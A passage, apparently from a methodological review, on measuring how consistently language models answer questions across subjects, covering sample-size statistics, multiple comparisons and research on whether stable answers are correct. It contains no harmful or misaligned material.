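(B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance between the items' true scores, W is the variance due to random answers, K is the number of repeats and n is the number of items. Raising K reduces only the second term, whereas raising n reduces both.

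In the example, the variance of the item scores is 0.20², or 0.04. Suppose that with ten repeats, 0.03 of this reflects real differences between items and 0.01 reflects randomness in the answers. The table shows the standard error of the difference between the two subjects under different designs.

| Items per subject | Repeats per item | Answers per subject | Standard error of the difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
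| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.028 |
| 175 | 10 | 1,750 | 0.021 |

Researchers need a standard error of about 0.021 to detect a difference of 0.06 with 80% power. With 50 questions, the standard error would never fall below 0.035, however many times they repeated each one. For the same total of 500 answers, asking 100 questions five times each would give a smaller standard error than asking 50 questions ten times each, although good questions usually cost more to produce than answers.

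Repeats are more valuable for comparing two models on one subject. Because both models answer the same questions, researchers can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question lowers this to about 8 points, and averaging over repeats as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Two subjects have no questions in common, so researchers can't compare them question by question. For a given number of questions, a map is therefore better at showing which of two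 models is more consistent in a subject than which of two subjects a model is more consistent in.

Variants of one question don't count as new items either. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to generate many versions of each school mathematics problem. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of a model's score across samples was 2.7 percentage points. When they were ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

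Survey researchers describe this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 for ten variants. The 100 problems therefore provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. (The measured spread grew even more than the formula predicts, largely because the samples from 100 templates used up much of a limited supply and so varied less than usual.)

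Consistency maps built from knowledge graphs can have the same problem, because many questions can depend on one fact. In the IBM study, a few links accounted for much of the disagreement about music genres, so the clusters in that subject probably contain much less independent information than the same number of unrelated clusters would. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions. On the reading test DROP, they were three times as large as the ordinary ones, but they are unreliable when there are few groups of related questions. In Qiu's data, a similar method that resamples whole templates produced intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, still short of the intended 95%.

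### Comparing many subjects at once

A map with many subjects will contain some differences that are due to chance. With 42 subjects, there are 42 × 41/2, or 861, pairs to compare. If the model were equally consistent in all 42 subjects, about 43 pairs would still look different at the 5% significance level.

The top and bottom of a ranking are especially misleading. If 42 subjects had the same true consistency, and each had 50 items whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, the highest and lowest subject scores would typically be about 0.12 apart, twice the gap in the earlier example.

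The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 861 pairs, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.00006, and detecting a difference of 0.06 between two subjects would take about 525 items in each instead of 175. Testing each subject only against the model's overall average is less demanding, with 42 tests and about two false alarms at the 5% level.

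Another option is to confirm surprising results on new questions. Zeng and colleagues didn't correct their tests for the number of groups, but they checked the results on questions they hadn't used to find the weak groups. Models generally scored below the chosen threshold on those questions too.

Xie and colleagues take a different approach that is useful for subjects with few questions. They estimate a model's ability in all subjects together and penalize estimates for departing from its overall ability. This makes sense for accuracy on MMLU, where models that do well in one subject usually do well in others (the median correlation between two subjects was 0.916). In simulations with 18 subjects of 50 to 100 questions each, the method gave better estimates overall than treating the subjects as unrelated or as identical. However, it may understate a model's unusual weakness in one small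 subject. To use the method for consistency, researchers would first need to check that consistency scores are similarly correlated across subjects.

### A test of security and privacy advice

In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 270 requests for advice or information that people had sent to chatbots, 30 in each of nine categories. They gave each request to every model ten times.

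To measure consistency, the researchers first wrote a checklist for each question, listing what a good answer should include. Three language models then extracted the sentences in each answer that were relevant to the checklist. For each of the 45 pairs of answers to a question, a specialized classifier scored how far the extracted sentences in one answer entailed those in the other. The researchers counted a question as consistently answered if the average score was above 0.5. The three language models also rated each answer's quality from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counting as good.

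| Model | Consistently answered | Average quality | Questions with average quality of at least 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Scout | 263 of 270 (97.4%) | 6.71 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 (97.0%) | 8.67 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 255 (94.4%) | 8.52 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 249 (92.2%) | 8.47 | 91% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 242 (89.6%) | 7.90 | 77% |

GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude could search the web, so their scores don't measure trained knowledge alone. Some of their inconsistency may come from finding different pages on different runs.

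Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from outside the 270 questions. A user assumed that a website must be safe because it used HTTPS, the system behind the padlock icon in a browser. Claude's two answers both scored at least 9 for quality. In one, Claude said that HTTPS guarantees both an encrypted connection and a certificate showing that the site controls its domain name. In the other, Claude said that HTTPS means only that the connection is encrypted. These contradict each other, and the first is more accurate. But in both answers Claude correctly told the user that a site with HTTPS can still be a scam, so the contradiction affects the explanation more than the advice.

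In another example, two Gemini answers recommended the same default permissions for files on Linux, but only one added stricter settings for private data. The answers differ in detail but don't contradict each other, although a user who saw only the shorter one might leave private files less protected.

The results by category are less informative than they appear. The table gives each category's highest average quality score and shows where Llama 4 answered all 30 questions consistently.

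| Category | Highest average quality | Llama 4 consistent on all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Account and authentication management | GPT-5.5, 8.59 | Yes |
| Application and data security | Claude, 8.88 | No |
| Data privacy and ethics | Gemini, 8.61 | No |
| Emerging technologies | GPT-5.5, 8.68 | Yes |
| Network and system security | Gemini, 8.79 | No |
| Online harassment and safety | GPT-5.5, 8.67 | No |
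| Platform policy and enforcement | GPT-5.5, 8.62 | Yes |
| Social engineering (such as scams and phishing) | Gemini, 8.95 | Yes |
| System compromise and exploitation | GPT-5.5, 8.84 | No |

Llama 4 gave inconsistent answers to only seven of the 270 questions, and four of the nine categories had none. If those seven had fallen at random across the categories, about four categories would still have had none. The results therefore give no reason to think that Llama 4 is more consistent on phishing than on network security.

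A perfect score on 30 questions is also compatible with a substantial failure rate. A model that answered 5% of such questions inconsistently would still have a 21% chance of getting through 30 without a failure. To find the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible, researchers can solve

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 0.095, or a failure rate of about 10%.

The ordinary formula for the standard error misses this uncertainty because it gives zero whenever every result is the same, even with only 30 questions. For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. With no failures in 30 questions, both give a 95% interval of zero to about 11% for the failure rate. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 questions per category without a failure.

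## Whether consistent answers are correct answers

A consistency score can be precise, with enough items and narrow error bars, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. People can use a consistency map to decide where to rely on a model only if stable answers are correct more often than unstable ones, and by a similar margin in every subject.

### The consistency hypothesis

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, named an assumption that many earlier methods had relied on. The consistency hypothesis holds that an answer is more likely to be wrong the more it differs from the model's other answers to the same question. A factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that has learned the fact should keep giving the right answer, while a model that is guessing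 should give varied answers.

The researchers tested three versions of the hypothesis:

- A correct answer resembles the other correct answers more than a wrong answer does.
- Correct answers resemble each other more than wrong answers resemble each other.
- A correct answer resembles all the model's other answers more than a wrong answer does.

The first version is almost true by definition, since correct answers to a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" have to share a word (here, "Canberra"). Only the third is useful when nobody knows which answers are correct.

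The researchers collected 30 answers to each question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and measured how many words each pair of answers had in common. They tested three versions of the idea that consistent answers are more likely to be correct, using eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries. All three versions held on average in every dataset. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the overlap with the model's other answers was 0.22 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

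The pattern is harder to establish for single questions. When Xiao and colleagues split Natural Questions into random groups, 60% of the groups showed a statistically significant effect once each group had about five questions. One question provides little data, and some questions reverse the pattern. If a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers Canberra six times and Sydney four times, each Canberra matches five of the other nine answers and each Sydney matches three, as the hypothesis predicts. If it answers Sydney six times and Canberra four times, the wrong answers match more of the others.

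Similarity to the other answers was still a useful guide to correctness overall. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models answered from memory, it had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the average probability of the words in the answer and 0.68 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

Two results suggest that the hypothesis holds less well for some ways of training and sampling a model. The gap in consistency between correct and wrong answers was smaller when all the answers were sampled at a low temperature, which leaves less variation to measure. It was also smaller on two of the three database datasets for a model with extra training on that task. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such training may make wrong answers less varied.

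### Consistent when right, inconsistent when wrong

The earlier study *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2024) had already turned the hypothesis into a standard for judging models. It requires a model to be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. Without the second requirement, consistency would carry no information about correctness.

The study tested 26 models, all now old, on 3,000 questions whose answers had been on Wikipedia before the models were trained. After a model answered a question, another model wrote 20 similar but different answers as alternatives. The first model then answered 20 multiple-choice versions of the question, each listing the model's original answer, three of the alternatives and an "unsure" option. Its consistency was the share of versions in which it chose its original answer.

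Every model in the table below repeated its right answers more often than its wrong ones. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show how much seeing a model repeat an answer helps a reader judge whether it is correct. They exclude questions the model declined to answer.

| Model | Chose its right answer again | Chose its wrong answer again | Share of original answers that were right | Share of repeated choices that were right |
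|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 1 7B | 37% | 25% | 45% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 89% | 53% | 44% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 62% | 67% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 94% | 78% | 62% | 66% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 92% | 82% | 34% | 37% |

Llama 3 70B Instruct was the most consistent of the 26 models in this test when its answers were right, but it also repeated most of its wrong answers. Seeing it repeat an answer raises the chance that the answer is right by only four percentage points, compared with 13 points for the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct. The gain depends on the ratio between the first two columns, which a consistency score doesn't show.

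The second requirement failed across the whole set of models. Models that were more consistent when right were also more consistent when wrong, with a correlation of 0.81, and both kinds of consistency rose with model size. Part of the correlation may come from the test format, because a model that handles multiple choice badly will fail to pick out its own answer whether or not that answer is correct. Llama 1 7B picked out its own correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five options. The correlation fell to 0.51 when the prompt included two examples of questions answered with "unsure".

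Zheng and colleagues also wrote 3,000 questions about future events and invented people, which no model could answer from its training. Llama 3 70B Instruct answered about 30% of them, and it repeated the same made-up answer 59% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 18% and repeated its answer 24% of the time. A model can therefore be fairly consistent even when its answers are made up.

### Eight sports leagues

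A small experiment from 2026 found a much closer link between consistency and accuracy. An engineering manager, who is not an AI researcher, wanted to know when to trust a model in critical work such as aerospace engineering. The test used eight sports leagues from around the world, from the National Football League (NFL) to the Finnish women's basketball league.

The investigator asked for each league's total playing time, in hours, in the season ending in 2023, including playoffs but not overtime. Answering requires the length of a game, the number of teams and games, and the playoff results. The investigator put each question to Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast five times, in separate sessions with memory off and web search on, and then repeated the whole procedure, for a total of 320 answers, or 64 sets of five.

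Two formulas turned each set of five into a pair of scores:

accuracy = 1 − |answer − true value| / true value, averaged over the five answers

stability = 1 − standard deviation / mean

Stability here means consistency adapted to numbers. Across the 64 sets, a linear fit to the stability scores accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.94), compared with 2% for the models' stated confidence.

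The five sets farthest from the line came from the two least covered leagues, Finnish women's basketball and Swedish hockey. Four of them were more stable than expected from their accuracy. In some of them, the model neither knew nor looked up the number of games in the season, and its guesses were all too high.

To find such cases without an answer key, the investigator turned web search off and asked each model for the winning score in the final game of each of five seasons. If a model declined to answer about a league and season, the investigator assumed that its training hadn't covered them and dropped the case. Cases where the model answered were kept, even if the score was wrong. This left 52 sets and raised R² to 0.995.

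The formulas alone produce much of the pattern in these figures. Suppose four of the five answers are exactly right and the fifth is too high.

| Answers | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four right, one 10% too high | 98% | 96% |
| Four right, one 30% too high | 94% | 87% |
| All five 30% too high | 70% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the same error lowers both scores by nearly the same proportion, whatever its size, so results like these lie close to a straight line. This happened with the NFL, where ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok each counted total game time instead of playing time in one answer out of five. Since 79% of all the answers were more than 98% accurate, isolated mistakes probably account for many of the low scores. In the third row, the two scores no longer move together, and the Finnish and Swedish results show the same pattern to a lesser degree.

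The study also asked only one question per league, always of the same type and with a numerical answer. The models could search the web, so their scores reflect what they found as well as what they had learned. The investigator tested the trend line on new runs and found a maximum error of 3.6 percentage points, but those runs used the same leagues and the same question. The investigator describes the work as exploratory and better suited to suggesting hypotheses than confirming them.

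### Training coverage

The league results suggest that differences between subjects come partly from how much training data a model had about each one. The investigator used the number of Google search results for each league as a rough measure of this. Gemini's accuracy was high for leagues with more than about 50 million results and dropped quickly below that. It was lowest for the three leagues with the fewest results.

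Researchers with access to training data have measured coverage more directly. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal and colleagues, 2023) found that models answer a factual question correctly more often when more of their training documents relate to it. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2024) estimated the density of training data around a question and found that this helps predict accuracy.

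How often a fact appears in the training data could explain why consistency and accuracy often rise together. Repeated exposure to a fact concentrates the model's probability on one answer, which makes the answer stable and, if the sources were right, correct. When a fact appears rarely, the model's answers may vary, and a consistency test will detect the problem. But the model may instead fall back on a default, such as the usual length of a season in better-known leagues, and give much the same wrong answer every time.

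Good coverage can also produce stable errors. If a misconception appears more often in the training text than its correction, training on more of that text will make the wrong answer more stable. A low score on a map is a reasonable hint of thin coverage, but a high score could mean good coverage of the truth, good coverage of a mistake, or a default answer.

Few users can check which of these applies, because the leading developers publish little about their training data. The question about final scores is meant to get around this, but it works only if models decline to answer when they lack the information. Gemini 3 Flash always gave an answer, even about seasons after its training had ended, so the question could not filter out any of its results.

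### Stability inside the model

Another way to look for well-supported knowledge is to examine the model's internal activity. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct answers are more dependable when the internal state behind them stays the same. An internal state is a long list of numbers that the model computes as it reads a question. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space, so two states can be close together or far apart.

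The study covered 16 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its 4,411 items comprised 2,592 facts of 21 types, such as people's native languages, and 1,819 mathematics problems. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask about each item in its original form, then in paraphrases, in other formats, with added context and in other languages, for a total of 76,766 queries.
2. Record the model's state just before it produces the first word of its answer, and average the states for each kind of query.
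3. Remove any shift that affects all items alike, such as the shift caused by changing the language. This accounted for 93% to 96% of the squared movement.
4. Measure the movement that remains.

The researchers then calculated two scores. The item-level score compares an item's remaining movement with the typical distance between two items of the same type. It is 1 if the item hasn't moved and 0.5 if it has moved as far as the typical distance. For example, the 18th-century writer Aagje Deken spoke Dutch. If rewording the question about her native language moved the model's state as far as the typical distance between two people's entries, that fact would score 0.5.

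The group-level score covers all items of one type. It ranks every pair of items from closest to farthest apart, then measures how similar the ranking stays when the questions change form. The score doesn't drop if the whole group shifts or rotates, as long as the items keep their arrangement. A score of 1 means the ranking is unchanged.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the scores predict correctness, using only items that a model had answered correctly in their original form. They held out one kind of query at a time, calculated both scores from the others, and measured accuracy on the held-out queries. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

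| Score | Accuracy with high stability | Accuracy with low stability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Item level | 83.8% | 66.3% |
| Group level | 90.1% | 65.8% |

The group-level result is directly relevant to consistency maps because a map also gives one score to a whole group of questions. All the items started with a correct answer, but about a third of the answers in the unstable groups failed when the question changed form, compared with a tenth in the stable groups. The other models shown had differences in the same direction. So at least one kind of stability can separate a model's stronger areas from its weaker ones.

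This result may not apply to consistency maps. The score measures the arrangement of internal states, while a consistency map measures answers, and the two may not rank subjects in the same order. A type of fact, such as native language, is also much narrower than a subject such as law. The comparison was between quarters of the groups, and a quarter of 21 types of fact is only about five. Some of those types may be easier, which would make both the internal states and the answers more stable.

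The internal scores also added little to what the outputs already showed. For the same family's 7-billion-parameter model, a predictor based on output features had an AUROC of 0.715 for spotting answers that would fail, and adding both internal scores raised it to 0.733. The group-level score contributed more than the item-level score, but its estimates for single groups were reliable in only 47% of cases with 50 items, rising to 86% with 100 and 100% with 200.

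The link between stability and accuracy largely disappeared in comparisons between models. Gemma-3-1B solved only 2% of the mathematics problems and OLMo-2-32B solved 61%, but Gemma's item-level stability on those problems was higher (0.684 versus 0.624). Qwen2.5's average accuracy rose from 78% at 14 billion parameters to 81% at 32 billion, while both stability scores fell. A small model's internal states can apparently be stable without containing the right answer.

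### Errors that repeat

Studies so far have found that a model's more consistent answers tend to be correct more often. How well a map of consistency indicates correctness depends on how common the exceptions are and whether they cluster in particular subjects.

In 2025, Wolfram and Schein reported in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* that GPT-4o made the same mistakes however they phrased the prompt, and even when they changed its language. But when they used substantially different prompts that relied on the same underlying information, the results often conflicted. A map based on paraphrase tests can therefore miss errors that related questions would expose, as with the scientist's birth year and her age.

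Some repeated errors concern facts that the model can recall correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in seven small and medium-sized open models. They first selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling. They then added text before each question. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob was taking a test he only needed to pass.

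The models now got some of these questions wrong, and the researchers measured how certain they were of the wrong answers. One of the three measures was semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still on the "certain" side. (This is a share of the errors on facts the models knew, so the share of all answers is much smaller.)

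These high-probability errors overlapped between the two prompts more than chance would predict. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the overlap was 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. Models trained to follow instructions were more certain of their errors than the base models they came from. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

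A consistency test can catch such an error by comparing the child's question with the plain one, because the model gets the plain one right and the two answers conflict. If the test only repeats the child's question, the model will seem stable. Simhi and colleagues found that agreement between repeated samples was the least effective of the three methods they tried for filtering out these errors. They deliberately left out the harder case, in which the model has learned the wrong answer and gives it in every context.

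Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) use errors of this kind to argue in *Position* that most methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty only sort its answers into clusters, and so measure internal consistency, not factual correctness. They are right that consistency can't establish whether any single answer is correct, but the clusters still carry information about correctness on average, as an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia questions shows.

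One remedy is to compare the model's answers with a second model's. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports that when a model's own answers barely vary, different models disagree more on wrong answers than on right ones. In KonTest, too, few errors were common to all four models. But comparing models won't expose a misconception that they all learned from similar training text.

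### Direct and step-by-step questions

Another remedy is to have the same model answer by a different route. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that combine several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. A model can answer directly, or it can list the founding members, name their capitals and then pick the northernmost. The researchers checked every breakdown into steps by hand, so a model that gets each step right must reach the right final answer.

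One study tested nine models, without web search, on 1,433 questions from six datasets. Each model answered directly, then with all the steps in one prompt, and then with each step in a separate prompt. Across combinations of model and dataset, direct and step-by-step answers agreed more often when accuracy was higher, with a correlation of up to 0.98.

Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because two sets of highly accurate answers must mostly agree, although answers can also agree and be wrong. GPT-5.1 answered 86.2% of the questions in the Mintaka dataset correctly when asked directly and 86.9% with the steps in one prompt. Even if it never missed the same question both ways, both answers would be right, and so would agree, on at least 73% of the questions.

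Madhwal and colleagues also report that correct direct answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka were 50 times as likely to agree with the step-by-step answer as to conflict with it. This ratio doesn't measure how often consistent answers are correct, which is what a user needs to know. A model that always gave the same answer both ways would have an infinite ratio even if most of its answers were wrong.

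AUROC is a better measure because it takes the wrong answers into account. The table shows how well disagreement between the direct answer and the one-prompt breakdown identified wrong direct answers.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bamboogle | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Mintaka | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| HotpotQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| FRAMES | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
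| CRAG | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| MuSiQue | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Every score is well above chance, even though agreement is recorded only as yes or no. A conflict between two answers is much stronger evidence of an error on some datasets than on others, and the difference is large enough to matter for a subject-by-subject map. Madhwal and colleagues explain that on difficult sets such as CRAG, the strongest models can reach the same wrong answer by both routes. For GPT-5.1 on CRAG, asking "Are you sure?" worked better than comparing the two answers, with an AUROC of 0.74, and combining the two methods raised it to 0.81.

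When a model's direct and step-by-step answers conflict, both can be wrong, as they were in two-thirds of the conflicts examined in the strongest models.

### Three different claims

"Consistency predicts accuracy" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them doesn't automatically support the others.

**Within a subject, a model's stable answers are more likely to be right than its unstable ones.** This claim has the best support. It fits the results for TriviaQA, item-level internal states, step-by-step questions and C3, although C3 was barely better than chance on high school statistics. Consistency is least useful for ranking answers where a model has many stable errors.

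**Consistency ranks a model's subjects by accuracy.** On this claim, if a model is more consistent on law than on music, its law answers are more often right. People rely on this when they use a consistency map to decide where to trust a model, but it doesn't follow from the first claim. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two subjects.

| | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable answers | 70 | 85 |
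| Stable answers that are right | 63 (90%) | 51 (60%) |
| Unstable answers | 30 | 15 |
| Unstable answers that are right | 9 (30%) | 3 (20%) |
| Overall accuracy | 72% | 54% |

In both subjects, stable answers are far more likely to be right than unstable ones. But subject B is more consistent than subject A and still less accurate, because more of its stable answers are wrong. A map of consistency would therefore rank the two subjects in the wrong order for accuracy.

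There is little direct evidence on this second claim. The group-level scores from Shi and colleagues support it, but they describe internal states and narrow types of fact. The results for the sports leagues also support it, but with only one question each. In the clinical study, a model's consistency on a medical concept did not predict how many mistakes it made on that concept.

Accurate models tend to be consistent, partly because right answers have to agree, but consistency is a less dependable sign of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that models with better factual scores were more consistent in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Shi and colleagues found that internal stability did not rise steadily with accuracy. In the clinical study, the more consistent models repeated more of their mistakes.

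Researchers could test the second claim by scoring accuracy on a sample of questions in each subject and checking whether the two rankings match. With only eight subjects, as in IBM's map, this would be a weak test, because the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. It would take less work to verify 50 stable answers in each subject, or 400 answers across eight subjects. If 40 of the 50 were right, the estimated accuracy would be 80%, give or take 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish subject A from subject B.

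## Whether different tests draw the same map

Even where consistent answers are usually correct, a consistency map can mislead because it may reflect the test more than the model. Suppose law is a model's most consistent subject on a paraphrase test but its least consistent on a test of logically related answers. At least one of the two resulting maps is a poor guide to the model's consistency in general, and a reader who saw only one couldn't tell whether to trust it.

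### Six ways to find what a model doesn't know

*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods researchers use to decide whether a model knows the answer to a question. It applies them to six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense about everyday scenes.

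They measured two kinds of agreement. Intra-method consistency is how much one method's verdicts agree before and after a trivial change to the prompt. The changes were extra spaces, a typo, reordered answer options, and a solved example such as "What is 2 + 2?" placed before the question. Cross-method consistency is how much two methods' verdicts agree on the same model and prompt.

The simplest measure of either kind of consistency is the share of questions that get the same verdict both times, but a method that calls almost everything "known" will automatically score well on it. For intra-method consistency, Zhao and colleagues therefore mainly used overlap, which is the number of questions that got a given verdict both times divided by the number that got it at least once. They calculated overlap separately for "unknown" and "known" verdicts, then took the harmonic mean, which is low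 if either figure is low. The table gives results for Mistral-7B on MMLU.

| Method | A question counts as unknown if | Share unknown | Same verdict after shuffling options | Overlap score after shuffling |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Token probability | The answer's probability is below a threshold | 23% | 75% | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence | The model gives a confidence below a threshold | 50% | 76% | 0.61 |
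| Internal states | A classifier trained on the model's internal states predicts a gap | 63% | 81% | 0.60 |
| None of the above | The model picks this option when it is added | 6% | 93% | 0.39 |
| More information | The model replies that it needs more information | 14% | 89% | 0.62 |
| Self-reflection | The model judges its own answer false | 49% | 63% | 0.46 |

"None of the above" classified 93% of questions the same way after shuffling. But of the questions it classified as unknown in at least one order, only 25% were unknown in both. The same overlap for known questions was 93%. The score is the harmonic mean of the two overlaps, 2(0.25)(0.93)/(0.25 + 0.93), or 0.39.

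Spaces and typos lowered scores less than shuffling did, and the solved example often lowered them more. With the solved example, Mistral's score on the "more information" method fell to 0.04. The example ended by answering "No" when asked whether more information was needed. The model seems to have copied that answer, since the share of unknown questions dropped from 14% to 1% or less. Larger models didn't reliably give more stable verdicts.

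Agreement between methods was worse. On HellaSwag, "stated confidence" and "none of the above" agreed on only about 7% of questions for Mistral. One method classified 99.4% of the questions as unknown and the other 6.8%, so they could have agreed on at most about 7.4%. They might have ranked the questions in the same order of difficulty but used different thresholds. Zhao and colleagues found that the automatic procedure for setting thresholds sometimes chose values as extreme as 0.98 or 0.01. When they replaced the extreme values with 0.5, the overlap score for "stated confidence" after shuffling rose from 0.05 to 0.48.

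On MMLU, the same two methods agreed on about 54% of questions. Given how many questions each method classified as unknown, they would have agreed on about 50% by chance and could have agreed on at most 57%.

The study gives strong evidence that the amount a model appears to know depends on the method. Mistral "knows" 37% of the MMLU questions by one method and 94% by another. The evidence on the ranking of subjects is only indirect, because Zhao and colleagues compared the methods' verdicts on individual questions, not on whole subjects. A thousand questions spread over MMLU's 57 subjects would leave about 18 for each, too few to rank them. If one method is stricter than another by the same amount in every subject, their maps will show different scores but rank the subjects in the same order.

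### Contradictions that aren't real

Some of the disagreement a test records comes from the test itself. This matters most when it affects some subjects more than others, because the map then shows differences between subjects that come from the test, not the model.

**Paraphrases that change the meaning.** Faghih and colleagues screened their paraphrases with unusual care. They discarded those that shared too many words with the original, had GPT-4.1-mini check the meaning of the rest, and kept only those that a separate classifier found to entail the original and be entailed by it. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that 92% to 98% of them meant exactly the same thing. But if 5% of paraphrases change the meaning, a set of five has a 23% chance of containing at least one bad one. Such errors therefore affect a score that counts any conflict in the set more than one that averages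 over pairs.

Rewording a question is probably more likely to change its meaning in technical subjects. Swapping "robbery" for "theft" is harmless in conversation but changes a legal question. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, treats "Is there X?" and "Is there any sign of X?" as equivalent, but a careful radiologist could answer no to the first and yes to the second.

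A model can give two answers to an ambiguous question without contradicting itself. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two correct answers, Tbilisi and Atlanta. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tested models on names with more than one meaning. The models chose the right meaning 85% of the time on average, and as little as 75% of the time when the prompt gave few clues. This ambiguity will affect subjects with many shared names, such as places and songs, more than chemistry.

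At least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there, according to *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025). A model trained on both versions may give both. Maps built from Wikidata have a related problem, because its classification errors are unevenly spread across fields. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) found these errors in at least 40% of sampled entries in most fields and in 80% or more in fields such as genetics.

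Astronomers knew of 82 moons of Saturn in 2019 and 274 in 2025. A model whose training text comes from both years was trained on two answers that were each correct when written. Facts that change like this are much more common in sport, politics and business than in ancient history.

**Mistakes in grading.** A language model usually decides whether two free-text answers match, and its decisions are unstable too. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a grading model can disagree with itself on an identical prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording a grader's instructions changed individual judgments, although the correlation with human ratings changed by at most 0.02.

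Suppose a model's answers always agree, but the grader wrongly marks 1% of matching pairs as different in geography and 8% in law. Geography will score 0.99 and law 0.92. A gap like this is plausible because answers in law are longer and harder to compare. Grader errors matter more if a single mismatch fails a question. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so with a 3% error rate the chance of at least one false mismatch is about 75% if the errors are independent.

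Multiple choice doesn't remove all grading problems. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, adding spaces apparently left Llama-3.1-70B's answers unchanged on about 90% of questions, while shuffling the options left only about 20% unchanged. The grading program probably compared letters, so if the correct option moved from A to C, a model that chose it both times would be counted as changing its answer.

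The choice of labels can also change what counts as a conflict. Faghih and colleagues sorted answers to factual questions into "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". On SimpleQA, the small model Qwen3-1.7B gave conflicting results for 47% of questions but answered only about 1% of them correctly. Almost all of those conflicts must therefore be between a wrong answer and no answer, which reflects a change in the model's willingness to guess. Two different wrong answers wouldn't have counted as a conflict, because both would be labelled "incorrect".

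Researchers could estimate how many of the recorded contradictions are real by having specialists review a random sample from each subject. If 90% are real in geography but only 60% in law, the raw scores for the two subjects aren't comparable.

### Is sensitivity to wording a scoring error?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity to prompts in earlier studies came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 versions of the instructions, and scored the results in two ways.

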